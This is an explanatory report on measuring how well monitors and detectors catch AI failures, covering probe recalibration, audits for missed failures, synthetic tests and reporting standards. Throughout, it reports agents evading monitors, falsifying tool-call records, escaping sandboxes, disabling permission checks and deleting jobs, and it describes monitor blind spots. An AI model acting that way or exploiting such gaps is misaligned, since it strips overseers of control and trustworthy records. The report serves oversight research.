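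Recalibration uses only harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the detector still catches failures. If an update destroyed the signal completely, failures and harmless sessions would have the same distribution of scores. The developer could still find a threshold that flags 1% of harmless sessions, but it would flag only 1% of failures. In the running example at a 0.1% base rate, the detector would catch one failure instead of 90, while total alerts would fall only from 1,089 to 1,000.

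Shire and Kim found nothing that severe, but recalibration did not always restore recall. The worst-affected Mistral probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after recalibration. On a second dataset, its recall fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other cells, recall was close to its old level or higher. They could measure this only because they had labelled harmful prompts.

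A very low target false-positive rate also requires many more stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten prompts determine the threshold, and the resulting false-positive rate typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points. With a 0.1% target, a single prompt would determine the threshold, so the developer would need about 10,000 prompts for the same relative accuracy.

The stored prompts also have to resemble current harmless traffic. If the probe reads users' prompts, the developer can reuse them. If it reads the model's replies or actions, the developer has to generate new ones with the updated model, and someone has to confirm that they are harmless.

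Setting the threshold from unlabelled live traffic avoids storing prompts but makes the threshold depend on the base rate. One such method keeps the share of flagged traffic the same before and after the update. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5% between the two samples, recall after the adjustment was only 20% to 32%, because harmful prompts took up most of the allowed flags. When a failure becomes rarer, the method instead produces more false alerts. At a base rate of 1%, the running example's detector flags 1,890 sessions. If the base rate fell to 0.1% and the developer kept flagging 1,890, roughly 1,800 alerts would be false instead of 999.

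Duan's map doesn't reliably fix the threshold either. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting it on 27 cells, including some from their own fine-tuned models. AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cells with one method and in 13 with the other. A developer who uses such a map still has to measure the false-positive rate. Tampering with the update or the stored prompts could also make a weakened detector appear sound, so developers need to control access to both.

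### Probes that carry over

Some probes rank sessions about as well after quite large updates as before them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-following version and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text from its stronger R1 model. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the dataset used to train the probes, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

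The updates had changed the activations considerably. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one in each model, and found that the updates had rotated it by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weights w, and some of the rotation may have been at right angles to w. The size of the angle predicted the change in AUROC poorly.

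The thresholds carried over less well. On the base models, the probes at their default setting flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. Thresholds could also fail on new data without any model update. One that caught 90% of harmful prompts in the training dataset caught only 19% to 34% of those from another source.

These AUROC results are much better than Duan's for fine-tuned models, possibly because Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, chose the layer where each probe worked best, while Duan combined results from six fixed layers. Shire and Kim did see larger drops in AUROC at other layers, but they consider the difference from Duan's results unexplained. The studies also used different models, datasets and targets.

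Bakker and Louizos instead designed probes to be portable. They choose several hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new session by how far its activations are from those of each anchor. The distance is the angle between the two lists of activations:

distance(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, every session becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The probe takes these angles as input instead of the activations. To use the probe on a different model, the developer only has to run the anchors through that model once, without labelling anything.

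On average, probes moved to a different model kept at least 85% of their AUROC's margin over 0.5, the value expected by chance. Anchors also helped when the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 in AUROC, while probes that combined anchors from several layers lost 0.001 to 0.042.

Recall at a low false-positive rate fell more than AUROC here too. In one safety task, moving a probe to another model reduced its AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890 and its recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 99.5% to 76.0%. That false-positive rate is ten times the one in the running example.

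Portable probes can also fail completely. A transferred probe trained to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct had an AUROC of about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, almost no better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.79, so the model's activations did contain the information. Without labelled examples from the new model, a developer could not have directly discovered that the transferred probe had stopped working.

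## How can missed failures be counted when failures are rare?

Reviewers can measure a detector's precision by reading the sessions it flagged. Recall is much harder to measure because it also depends on how many failures the detector missed, and those are scattered among a huge number of unflagged sessions.

Suppose the running example's detector scores 1,000,000 sessions at a base rate of 0.01%, so 100 sessions contain the failure. It flags 90 of these along with 9,999 harmless sessions. The other 989,911 sessions go unflagged, and 10 of them contain failures. About one flagged session in 112 contains a failure, compared with about one unflagged session in 99,000. Reading every flagged session would show the developer the 90 caught failures but not the 10 missed ones, which are also needed to calculate recall, 90 / (90 + 10).

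### Auditing a random sample

The simplest way to look for misses is to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. A 5% sample contains about 49,500 sessions. Each of the 10 missed failures has a 5% chance of being in it, so the auditors find 0.5 on average and have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding none.

The sample is a twentieth of the unflagged sessions, so each miss in it counts as 20. The table shows the possible results if the auditors make no mistakes.

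| Misses found | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 20 | 82% |
| 2 | 7% | 40 | 69% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 60 or more | 60% or less |

The estimated number of misses is right on average, but no single audit can produce an estimate equal to the true recall of 90%. Auditors who read 49,500 sessions will most likely find no misses. By the rule of three, up to about 60 misses would still be plausible, so the auditors could conclude only that recall is between 60% and 100%.

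To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the auditors would need to read about 256,000 sessions. To estimate the number of misses with a standard error of three, they would need to read more than half of the unflagged sessions. If the base rate were 5%, they would find about 250 misses by reading 5% of the unflagged sessions, and could measure recall to within about one percentage point.

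A developer could instead pool the results of small audits over many months. That works only if the model, the detector and the traffic stay much the same during that time, and developers often release new models sooner.

### Sampling high-scoring sessions more heavily

Auditors can find more misses with the same number of reviews if they concentrate on sessions that scored just below the threshold. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, about eight of the ten misses are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions. The table shows an audit that reads half of those sessions and a small share of the other unflagged ones.

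| Unflagged sessions | Number | Misses | Share read | Sessions read | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 50,000 | 8 | 50% | 25,000 | 2 |
| All others | 939,911 | 2 | 2.5% | 23,498 | 40 |

The weight corrects for the uneven sampling. If πᵢ is the chance that the audit includes session i, a miss found in that session counts as 1/πᵢ misses, which statisticians call an inverse-probability weight:

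estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the misses found

If the auditors choose each session independently, the standard error of this estimate is

√(sum of (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ over all misses)

The standard error of the estimated number of misses is √(10 × 0.95/0.05), or about 14, for the random audit and √(8 × 1 + 2 × 39), or about nine, for the weighted audit. With the weighted audit, the auditors find about four misses on average, and the chance of finding none is below 1%.

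Most of the remaining error comes from the two low-scoring misses. About 95% of the time, the auditors find neither, so they typically estimate around eight misses and 92% recall. If they find one, it adds 40 misses to the estimate, and estimated recall drops to about 65%.

The weighted estimate is right on average however well the scores track failures, provided every session has a known chance of selection above zero. But the smaller standard error depends on the misses having high scores. If the ten misses were a new kind of failure that the detector scored no higher than harmless sessions, only about one in 20 would be in the top group, and the standard error would be about 19, worse than with a random audit. Even if the auditors found no misses in the low-scoring group, it could still contain as many as about 120, because they read only 2.5% of it. A developer worried about new kinds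 of failure therefore needs to keep reading a reasonable share of the low-scoring sessions, or choose sessions using a second detector that relies on different evidence.

In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) developed a version of this method for tasks such as record linkage (finding records that refer to the same person or thing), where there can be a million or more non-matches for every match. A model first estimates how likely each item is to be a match. As labels come in, the method adjusts which items people label next to make the final estimate as precise as possible. In their experiments, it had a lower average error than existing methods for the same number of labels.

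Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude also samples some kinds of traffic more heavily than others, although a language model does the first review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, gives one monitor's sampling rates as 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools, and roughly 0.02% of everything else. One failure found in each group would count as 4, 500 and 5,000 failures respectively. The commentary describes the lowest rate as inconsistent, so the weight of 5,000 is uncertain. It also reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended this monitoring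 to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

### When auditors make mistakes

In an audit of unflagged sessions, the auditors' own mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures. Suppose they wrongly label one harmless session in 1,000 as a failure. In the random audit, they would report about 50 harmless sessions as misses, compared with an average of 0.5 real misses. Since each reported miss counts as 20, the developer would estimate about 1,000 misses and put recall at 8% instead of 90%. Even if the auditors mislabeled only one harmless session in 10,000, estimated recall would be about 45%.

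An auditor looking for missed failures is in effect another detector, working at a base rate of 0.001%. For half of the reported misses to be real, auditors could wrongly report a failure in only about one of every 99,000 sessions. The same kind of mistake affects measured precision much less. If reviewers read all 9,999 false alerts and mistook one in 1,000 for a real failure, they would add about ten false catches to the 90 real ones, raising measured precision from 0.9% to 1.0%.

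A second reviewer can quickly check the 50 reported misses, but this helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first reviewer's mistakes, 25 false misses would remain and estimated recall would still be about 15%. Reviewers are likely to repeat each other's mistakes when a session is hard to judge, as with the mental health conversations on which clinicians often disagreed, and less likely to when they can check a fact, such as whether an agent ran the tests it reported.

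Auditors can also overlook failures. If they recognised only 70% of them, as the radiologists did with the inserted cancers, they would find seven of the ten misses in an audit of every unflagged session and estimate recall at 93%. This error is small compared with the effect of false labels, and the developer can correct for it by mixing known failures into the audit and measuring how many the auditors recognise.

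### Synthetic positives

Developers usually avoid these problems by testing the detector on synthetic positives, which are failures they have constructed or provoked on purpose. They know how many failures the test contains, so they can calculate recall directly.

Suppose the detector flags 45 of 50 synthetic positives. Measured recall is 90%, but another 50 of the same kind might give a different result. If p̂ is the share caught, n is the number tested and z is 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

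(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the detector catches 45 of 50 test failures, the interval for its recall is about 79% to 96%. If it catches 450 of 500, the interval is 87% to 92%. If the same recall held for real failures, the 79% to 96% interval would imply between 4 and 24 misses alongside the 90 catches in the running example. That range is much narrower than a random audit gives, and it requires 50 test sessions instead of 49,500 reviews.

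But the interval applies only to the kind of failure in the test. It accounts for chance in which 50 examples the developer used, but not for differences between those examples and real failures. It also assumes that the examples are independent. Fifty rewrites of five scenarios may contain little more information than the five scenarios.

Recall can vary considerably with how testers construct the failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the monitors that Anthropic uses during reinforcement learning. The monitors reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, after which around 40% of the hacks tested scored below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically adversarial because a model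 in training doesn't see the monitor's reasoning. Recall on hacks that a model invents by itself may differ from recall in either test.

A realistic test may also need synthetic positives in which the model tries to deceive the monitor. When a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors' instructions warned of the attack. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents learned to falsify the record of their tool calls. Investigators found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A synthetic transcript with an accurate record wouldn't test whether a monitor detects such tampering.

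For some kinds of failure, it is unclear whether a given example is a failure at all. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. A model that gives a false answer because its prompt told it to may simply be following instructions. A detector could catch every such answer and still miss a model that deceives people for reasons of its own. The researchers think several proposed workarounds are valuable but probably not enough on their own.

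### Failures from older models

Recorded failures from earlier models are useful because a model really produced them, often in ordinary use. They make a good regression test. If the detector used to flag them and no longer does, something has gone wrong with the detector or the software around it.

Passing that test is weak evidence that a detector will work on a new model. The detectors trained on GPT-4's writing still recognised it when they missed almost all of GPT-5's. To test an activation probe, the developer also has to run the old transcripts through the new model, so the probe is tested on the new model's activations for behaviour that the new model might never produce.

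The collection may also overstate recall on the old model. Suppose it contains 92 failures, of which the detector found 90 and staff found two that it had missed. Measured recall would be 98%, even if the old traffic contained many more failures that nobody noticed. To measure recall, the developer should count only failures that people found without the detector's help, which may leave very few.

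### Cases that employees reported

Employees' reports are one way to find failures that a monitor may have missed. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees noticed a random selection of failures, the share of their reports that the monitor also flagged would be a fair estimate of its recall. But GovAI points out that employees may catch only the obvious cases.

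Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A blood test may detect most advanced tumours and miss many early ones, which release less of the substance it measures. If researchers evaluate the test on hospital patients with advanced cancer, its recall will look higher than in screening, where more tumours are early. If they compare those patients with young, healthy volunteers, the false-positive rate will probably look too low as well, because other illnesses can raise the level of the same substance.

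For a monitor, suppose 40 of 100 failures are obvious and 60 are subtle, and the monitor catches all of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones. Its overall recall is the average for the two kinds, weighted by how common each is:

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%

Employees report 20 obvious failures, all of which the monitor has flagged. The 95% interval for recall is about 84% to 100%, which excludes the true value. More reports of the same kind would make the developer more confident in an estimate that is too high.

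Employees are especially likely to notice failures that do visible damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the agent nor the sub-agents were monitored, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. If a sub-agent had slightly altered the jobs' results instead, both the monitor and the staff might have missed it.

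### Replaying a known incident

A developer can also run the recorded activity from a past incident through its current monitors, as OpenAI did with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that it was testing with reduced safeguards. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it believes the alert would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services.

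OpenAI ran this test itself, on a known case that had prompted it to expand the system. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay, and NDTV Profit cautions that the replay doesn't establish that the system would catch every similar incident in time. The replay shows that the system can recognise this recorded behaviour and how long the alert takes, but not how quickly staff would have understood the alert or what the agents would have done if someone had tried to stop them.

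An incident involving many agents gives a monitor many chances to detect it. If 300 agents take part and the monitor has only a 1% chance of flagging each, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one, assuming the detections are independent. Catching a large group is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would catch a single agent that did the same thing.

In September, OpenAI's monitors flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes. This live detection is better evidence in one respect, because nobody had prepared the monitors for that case. The model, which was in training, had exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Today reports that the team could investigate while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

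However, neither the September case nor the replay gives a recall figure. The September case is known because the monitor caught it, and the public account could be exactly the same if the system had missed nine similar escapes. OpenAI knew the replay contained a failure, but it had chosen that failure and prepared for it.

Anthropic ran a similar test using incidents from 2026, when its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during four cybersecurity evaluations that mistakenly had internet access. It tested several safeguards on three of these incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that check Claude Code's actions would have blocked two of the three. With so few incidents, the 95% interval for the classifiers' recall is about 21% to 94%, too wide to be very informative. The new offline monitors, which read the chain of thought after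 the fact, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This gave Anthropic a specific weakness to repair.

Anthropic's first search for the incidents also missed one. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access and found three incidents. The scan left out some relevant transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident from January. Staff noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the search's detection rate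 extends down to about 51%, and Anthropic knew about all four incidents when it designed the search.

### From a flag to a human decision

Even a realistic synthetic attack tests only the parts of the system it passes through. GovAI examined offline monitoring, in which a model reads transcripts after an agent has acted and people review the suspicious ones. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about such monitoring of their internal agents. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts before anyone reviews them.

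The table gives an illustrative example with 50 synthetic attacks.

| Stage | Attacks remaining | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the transcript | 45 | 90% |
| The filters pass it to a reviewer | 27 | 54% |
| The reviewer escalates it | 22 | 44% |

A developer that published only the monitor's result would report 90% recall, although staff would act on fewer than half of the attacks. The 95% interval for the whole process's recall is about 31% to 58%.

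Filters may have to discard many transcripts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that about 50 transcripts a week go to manual review. If reviewers in the running example could read only 50 of the 10,089 flagged sessions, they would see at most half of the 100 failures, even with perfect filters. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it sometimes updates the filters without checking the effect on recall. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also includes a correction stating that its red-teaming covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

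Testers who give a transcript directly to the monitor also skip the step that decides what the monitor reads, so they won't discover if real transcripts of that kind never reach it. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring missed every call made by sub-agents, which the company fixed within a day. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested OpenAI's system as it was before its expansion. Diario TI reports that the monitor ran only when an agent returned control to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found.

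GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the whole process sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a misaligned model might really carry out.

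Multiplying the second and third figures gives end-to-end recall on the synthetic attacks, which is 54% × 81%, or 44%, in the example. The first figure is still necessary because an attack in unmonitored traffic goes undetected. The fourth matters because offline monitoring can sometimes catch an attack only after the harm is done.

To measure the second and third figures realistically, a developer could insert synthetic attacks into live traffic without telling reviewers which ones they are, much as researchers inserted mammograms with cancer into a hospital's normal work. The developer would have to insert only a few at a time. If half of the week's 50 transcripts were synthetic attacks, reviewers would see far more failures than usual and would probably recognise them better than in an ordinary week.

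## What should an evaluation of monitoring report?

An evaluation should report enough for an outsider to work out how many failures a monitor catches on the developer's own traffic and how many alerts people read for each failure caught. AUROC or recall alone isn't enough for that, and developers have no standard practice to follow. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists two relevant open problems: how to balance missed failures against false alarms, and how much traffic to monitor.

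### What to include

Eight items would cover most of what a reader needs:

1. State what counts as a failure and whether each rate is per message, per run or per user. Readers may otherwise mistake a low rate per message for a low rate per run.
2. Name the model versions that produced the failures and the harmless sessions. A detector can do well on an old model's failures and miss the new model's.
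3. Fix the threshold before the test, using separate data. Tuning it on the test set makes the error rates look better than they will be in use.
4. Give recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold, with counts and intervals. Catching 9 of 10 failures and catching 900 of 1,000 both give 90%, but the first is much weaker evidence.
5. Calculate precision at several stated base rates. Precision on a test set that is half failures can be ten times what reviewers will see.
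6. Describe the mix of harmless sessions and give the false-positive rate for each kind. A test set with few hard negatives makes the detector look more precise than it is.
7. Follow synthetic positives through the whole review process, as GovAI recommends. Readers may otherwise assume that staff act on everything the detector flags.
8. Report coverage and the time from the harmful action to the alert. Recall on monitored traffic doesn't help if the failure happens elsewhere, or if the alert arrives after the damage.

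Whether a rate is reported per call or per episode matters most for agents, because one episode gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that looks for calls in which an agent leaks information. At a nominal rate of 5% of calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag, so a developer that halted every flagged episode would interrupt most episodes.

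An evaluation that reports time to alert should also state when the measurement starts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a target of 30 minutes, counted from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity. An agent could have been misbehaving for hours before that. Evaluations should also report how much compute monitoring uses, because readers need this to judge whether a detector is worth running. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers.

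Numbers are better than descriptions, even when the numbers are small, because readers can compare them with the results of the next test. When OpenAI replayed past failures of its long-running model, it reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", which is too vague for that comparison.

### Seven recommendations for detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues end their study with seven recommendations for detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. With small changes, most also apply to other failures.

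| Recommendation | Use for other failures |
|---|---|
| Report AUROC, precision at a fixed threshold, and AUPRC recalculated for stated attack rates, with intervals | Applies unchanged |
| State the mix of harmless runs, with false-positive rates for each kind and recall for each attack pattern | Applies, with kinds of failure in place of attack patterns |
| Report what share of tool calls in the test use tools from the training data, and test on new tools | Applies only to detectors that use tool names; others can report which models and products were in the training data |
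| Fix thresholds without test data, and hide some tool names during training | The first half applies to any detector |
| Compare with a simple text classifier, and vary cues that an attacker controls | Applies, including to cues that a new model may change by itself, such as reply length |
| When a detector fails on a second benchmark, check whether one trained there succeeds | Applies to a change of model as well |
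| Test released and untrained monitors in the same way | Applies to any prompted model |

The sixth recommendation is especially useful after a model update. If a detector built on the old model fails on the new one, a developer can train a second detector on labelled sessions from the new model. If the second detector works, the signal is still there and the old detector is out of date. If it fails too, the developer may need different evidence, such as network logs.

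Their list covers the detector but not what happens after an alert. It omits coverage, time to alert and the share of failures that reviewers recognise, because the study scored finished runs from public benchmarks.

### When a threshold misses its target

A developer may fix a threshold in advance and still get far more false alarms than planned. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested this on four datasets. For each, Gao specified eight things: what the monitor predicts, what information a rival monitor may use, what may not recur across the training, threshold-setting and test data (such as the same request), when the monitor reads the score, what counts as one alarm, which rival to compare with, how to set the threshold, and what resources the monitor uses. Gao fixed these choices before running the test on the two agent datasets. The other two analyses were retrospective,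 because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks.

Gao set thresholds on harmless cases separate from the training data and, except in the refusal dataset, from the test data. Each threshold had to keep the false-alarm rate within a budget of 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence, if the test cases came from the same distribution. The table shows results for monitors that combined an activation probe with features of the visible text.

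| Predicted event | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Recall | False alarms, 10% budget | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusal by the model | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Hijacked agent (AgentDojo) | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| Task failure by a web agent | 0.871 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

In the refusal dataset, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the published training set, 52 of them in the portion that Gao set aside for thresholds. Without those 207 requests, recall was about one percentage point lower at each budget.

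On AgentDojo, the false alarm rate was twice the 10% budget. The probe alone had a similar rate, 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, a rate that high would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed in some way. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual runs, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with a successful hijack.

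The web-agent test failed at an earlier step. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most α with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. That is 59 for a 5% budget, and Gao had 23. The monitor therefore raised no alarms at all, and Gao reported that no threshold was available instead of claiming a false-alarm rate of zero. The running example's 1% rate would need at least 299 harmless sessions, and a rate of 0.1% would need 2,995. With only the minimum number, the threshold has to equal the highest harmless score, which may leave very little recall.

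Gao's results show that a developer has to measure the false-positive rate again on current traffic, even after setting the threshold properly. They also show that the rate depends heavily on what counts as one case. Each AgentDojo case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a flag on any safe attempt counted as a false positive. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case and a new threshold, the combined monitor's false-positive rate at the 10% budget was 11.8%. Most deployed agents don't try a task ten times, so the doubling may not apply to them.

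The study is small in other ways. It had 38 hijacked cases, fewer than the 40 that Gao had required in advance, and both agent tests used one layer of one seven-billion-parameter model. Gao also didn't measure the cost of reviews, so the results can't show whether any of these monitors would be worth running.

### A completed report

The table fills in the eight items for the running example. All the numbers are illustrative.

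| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure and unit | An agent reports tests that it never ran; one session is one agent run |
| Models | 500 synthetic positives and 10,000 harmless sessions, all from the current version |
| Threshold | Fixed on separate sessions before the test |
| Recall | 450 of 500, or 90% (95% interval 87% to 92%) |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 10,000, or 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Precision | 48% at a base rate of 1%, 8% at 0.1%, 0.9% at 0.01% |
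| Harmless mix | 45 flags in 9,000 ordinary runs, 55 in 1,000 hard negatives |
| Whole process | Of 100 other synthetic positives in live traffic, 90 flagged and 76 escalated (67% to 83%) |
| Coverage | 95% of agent runs |
| Time to alert | Median 20 minutes after the false report, 90% within two hours |

Measuring the false-positive rate takes less reading than the table suggests. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of live sessions is almost entirely harmless, so reviewers only have to read the hundred or so sessions the detector flags and exclude the real failures from the count.

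The developer should also publish its estimate of the base rate. Suppose reviewers confirmed 76 failures last month among 100,000 monitored sessions. They escalate 76% of the synthetic positives, so the estimated number of real failures is 76 / 0.76, or 100, which gives a base rate of 0.1%. This estimate doesn't require a precise false-positive rate, because reviewers have already discarded the false alerts, but it assumes that the synthetic positives are about as hard to catch as real failures.

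Readers can use the row on harmless sessions to adapt the results to other traffic. The detector flags 0.5% of ordinary runs and 5.5% of hard negatives. If another company's harmless traffic contained 20% hard negatives instead of 10%, its false-positive rate would be 1.5%, and precision at a 0.1% base rate would fall from 8% to under 6%.

### Keep, recalibrate, retarget or retire

Suppose catching one failure is worth 100 reviews. Reviewers recognise 76 of every 90 flagged failures, so the break-even precision is about 1.2%. The detector's precision is 8%, well above break-even, so it is clearly worth keeping. The next table shows how different results would lead to different decisions.

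| Decision | Recall on current failures | False-positive rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Recalibrate | 99%, or 90% with a new threshold | 9%, or 1% with a new threshold | 0.1% |
| Retarget | 46%, though 90% on the old model's failures | 1% | 0.1% |
| Retire | 90% | 1% | At most 0.001% |

Recalibration is enough when a new threshold restores both the false-positive rate and the miss rate. An evaluation should report both, because a developer can always reduce alerts by raising the threshold. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their behaviour-and-tools detector to domains with entirely new tools, it flagged 50% to 72% of harmless runs. After they reset the threshold on 200 unlabelled runs to restore the original share of alerts, the false-positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%, compared with 12% to 32% in the same domains before the move. But with the same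 adjustment, the tool-sequence detector's calculated recall was only 12% to 27% at a 2% attack rate.

Retargeting means rebuilding the detector around the current model's failures. In the third row, the detector catches the old kind of failure but misses the new kind, so no reasonable threshold will help. The detector still catches 46 failures in about 1,045 alerts. This is well above break-even, so the developer should keep it running until a replacement has passed the same tests.

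The last row supports retiring the detector only because recall is still high, which shows that the detector isn't broken. The developer should also do the other checks described earlier, such as testing whether the detector itself keeps the failure rare.

### When to test again

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers recalibrate thresholds at fixed intervals, such as every month or quarter, and after model updates, changes to safety filters and large shifts in traffic. A monitoring report could commit the developer to repeating its tests at these same times.

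For each new model version, the developer should run the full set of tests, using failures and harmless sessions from that version. If the monitor is a probe, the developer should also rescore the stored harmless prompts before release.

If the alert rate shifts, the developer should measure the false-positive rate again. If the running example's detector raises an average of 1,089 alerts a month and the alerts are independent, the monthly count will usually fall within about 65 of that average. Real alerts tend to cluster, which makes the count vary more, so the developer should base the threshold for remeasuring on past variation. This threshold would miss the earlier example in which half the failures change kind, because alerts fall by only 44.

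A new kind of use, such as letting agents work for days instead of minutes, needs tests designed for it, even if the model and detector haven't changed. OpenAI found this with its long-running model.

After confirming a miss, the developer should search for similar cases. One miss doesn't show that recall has fallen, because even a detector with 90% recall misses about 10 of every 100 failures. The developer can make 20 variants of the missed failure and run the detector on them. If it catches 18, the original miss was probably bad luck, but if it catches only two, the detector misses most failures of that kind.

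People outside the monitoring team need a way to report such misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### How to read a falling alert count

Fewer alerts can mean that the model fails less often, that the detector catches less, or that people are using the model differently. When failures are rare, the total is weak evidence of any of these. In the running example, even if every failure disappeared, alerts would fall only from 1,089 to 1,000. Any larger drop has to include fewer alerts on harmless sessions.

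The total number of flags can also stay almost the same while recall drops. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) asks models to judge whether an agent made a decision that it should have disclosed to the user. Each benchmark had 50 cases that warranted disclosure and 50 that did not. In one benchmark, Kimi K3 flagged 76% of the cases that warranted disclosure and 22% of the others, for 49 flags in total. In another, its recall was 50%, but it flagged 40% of the other cases, for 45 flags in total.

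Confirmed failures are more informative than alerts, but a drop in them can have the same three causes. Suppose they drop from 76 to 38 a month. The table adds the share of synthetic positives that reviewers escalate and the number of occasions, which are sessions where a user asks the agent to run tests.

| Explanation | Confirmed failures | Synthetic positives escalated | Occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
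| Before the fall | 76 | 76% | 2,000 |
| The model fails less often | 38 | 76% | 2,000 |
| Recall is lower | 38 | 38% | 2,000 |
| Traffic is different | 38 | 76% | 1,000 |

To check whether recall has dropped, evaluators need to test the detector on new synthetic positives from the current model, because it may still recognise old examples. If recall is unchanged, dividing the estimated number of failures by the number of occasions shows whether the model has improved. The model failed on 5% of occasions before the fall. That rate drops to 2.5% if the model now fails half as often, and stays at 5% if only the traffic has changed.

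Some occasions can also be more likely than others to prompt the failure. SecurityBrief describes a case at OpenAI in which an agent disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps. The developer prompt had encouraged this behaviour, and after OpenAI reworded it, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. In such a case, the fall in incidents is real, but the model might behave just as badly if someone else wrote a prompt like the original. Rerunning a fixed set of old prompts on each new model would show whether the model itself has changed.

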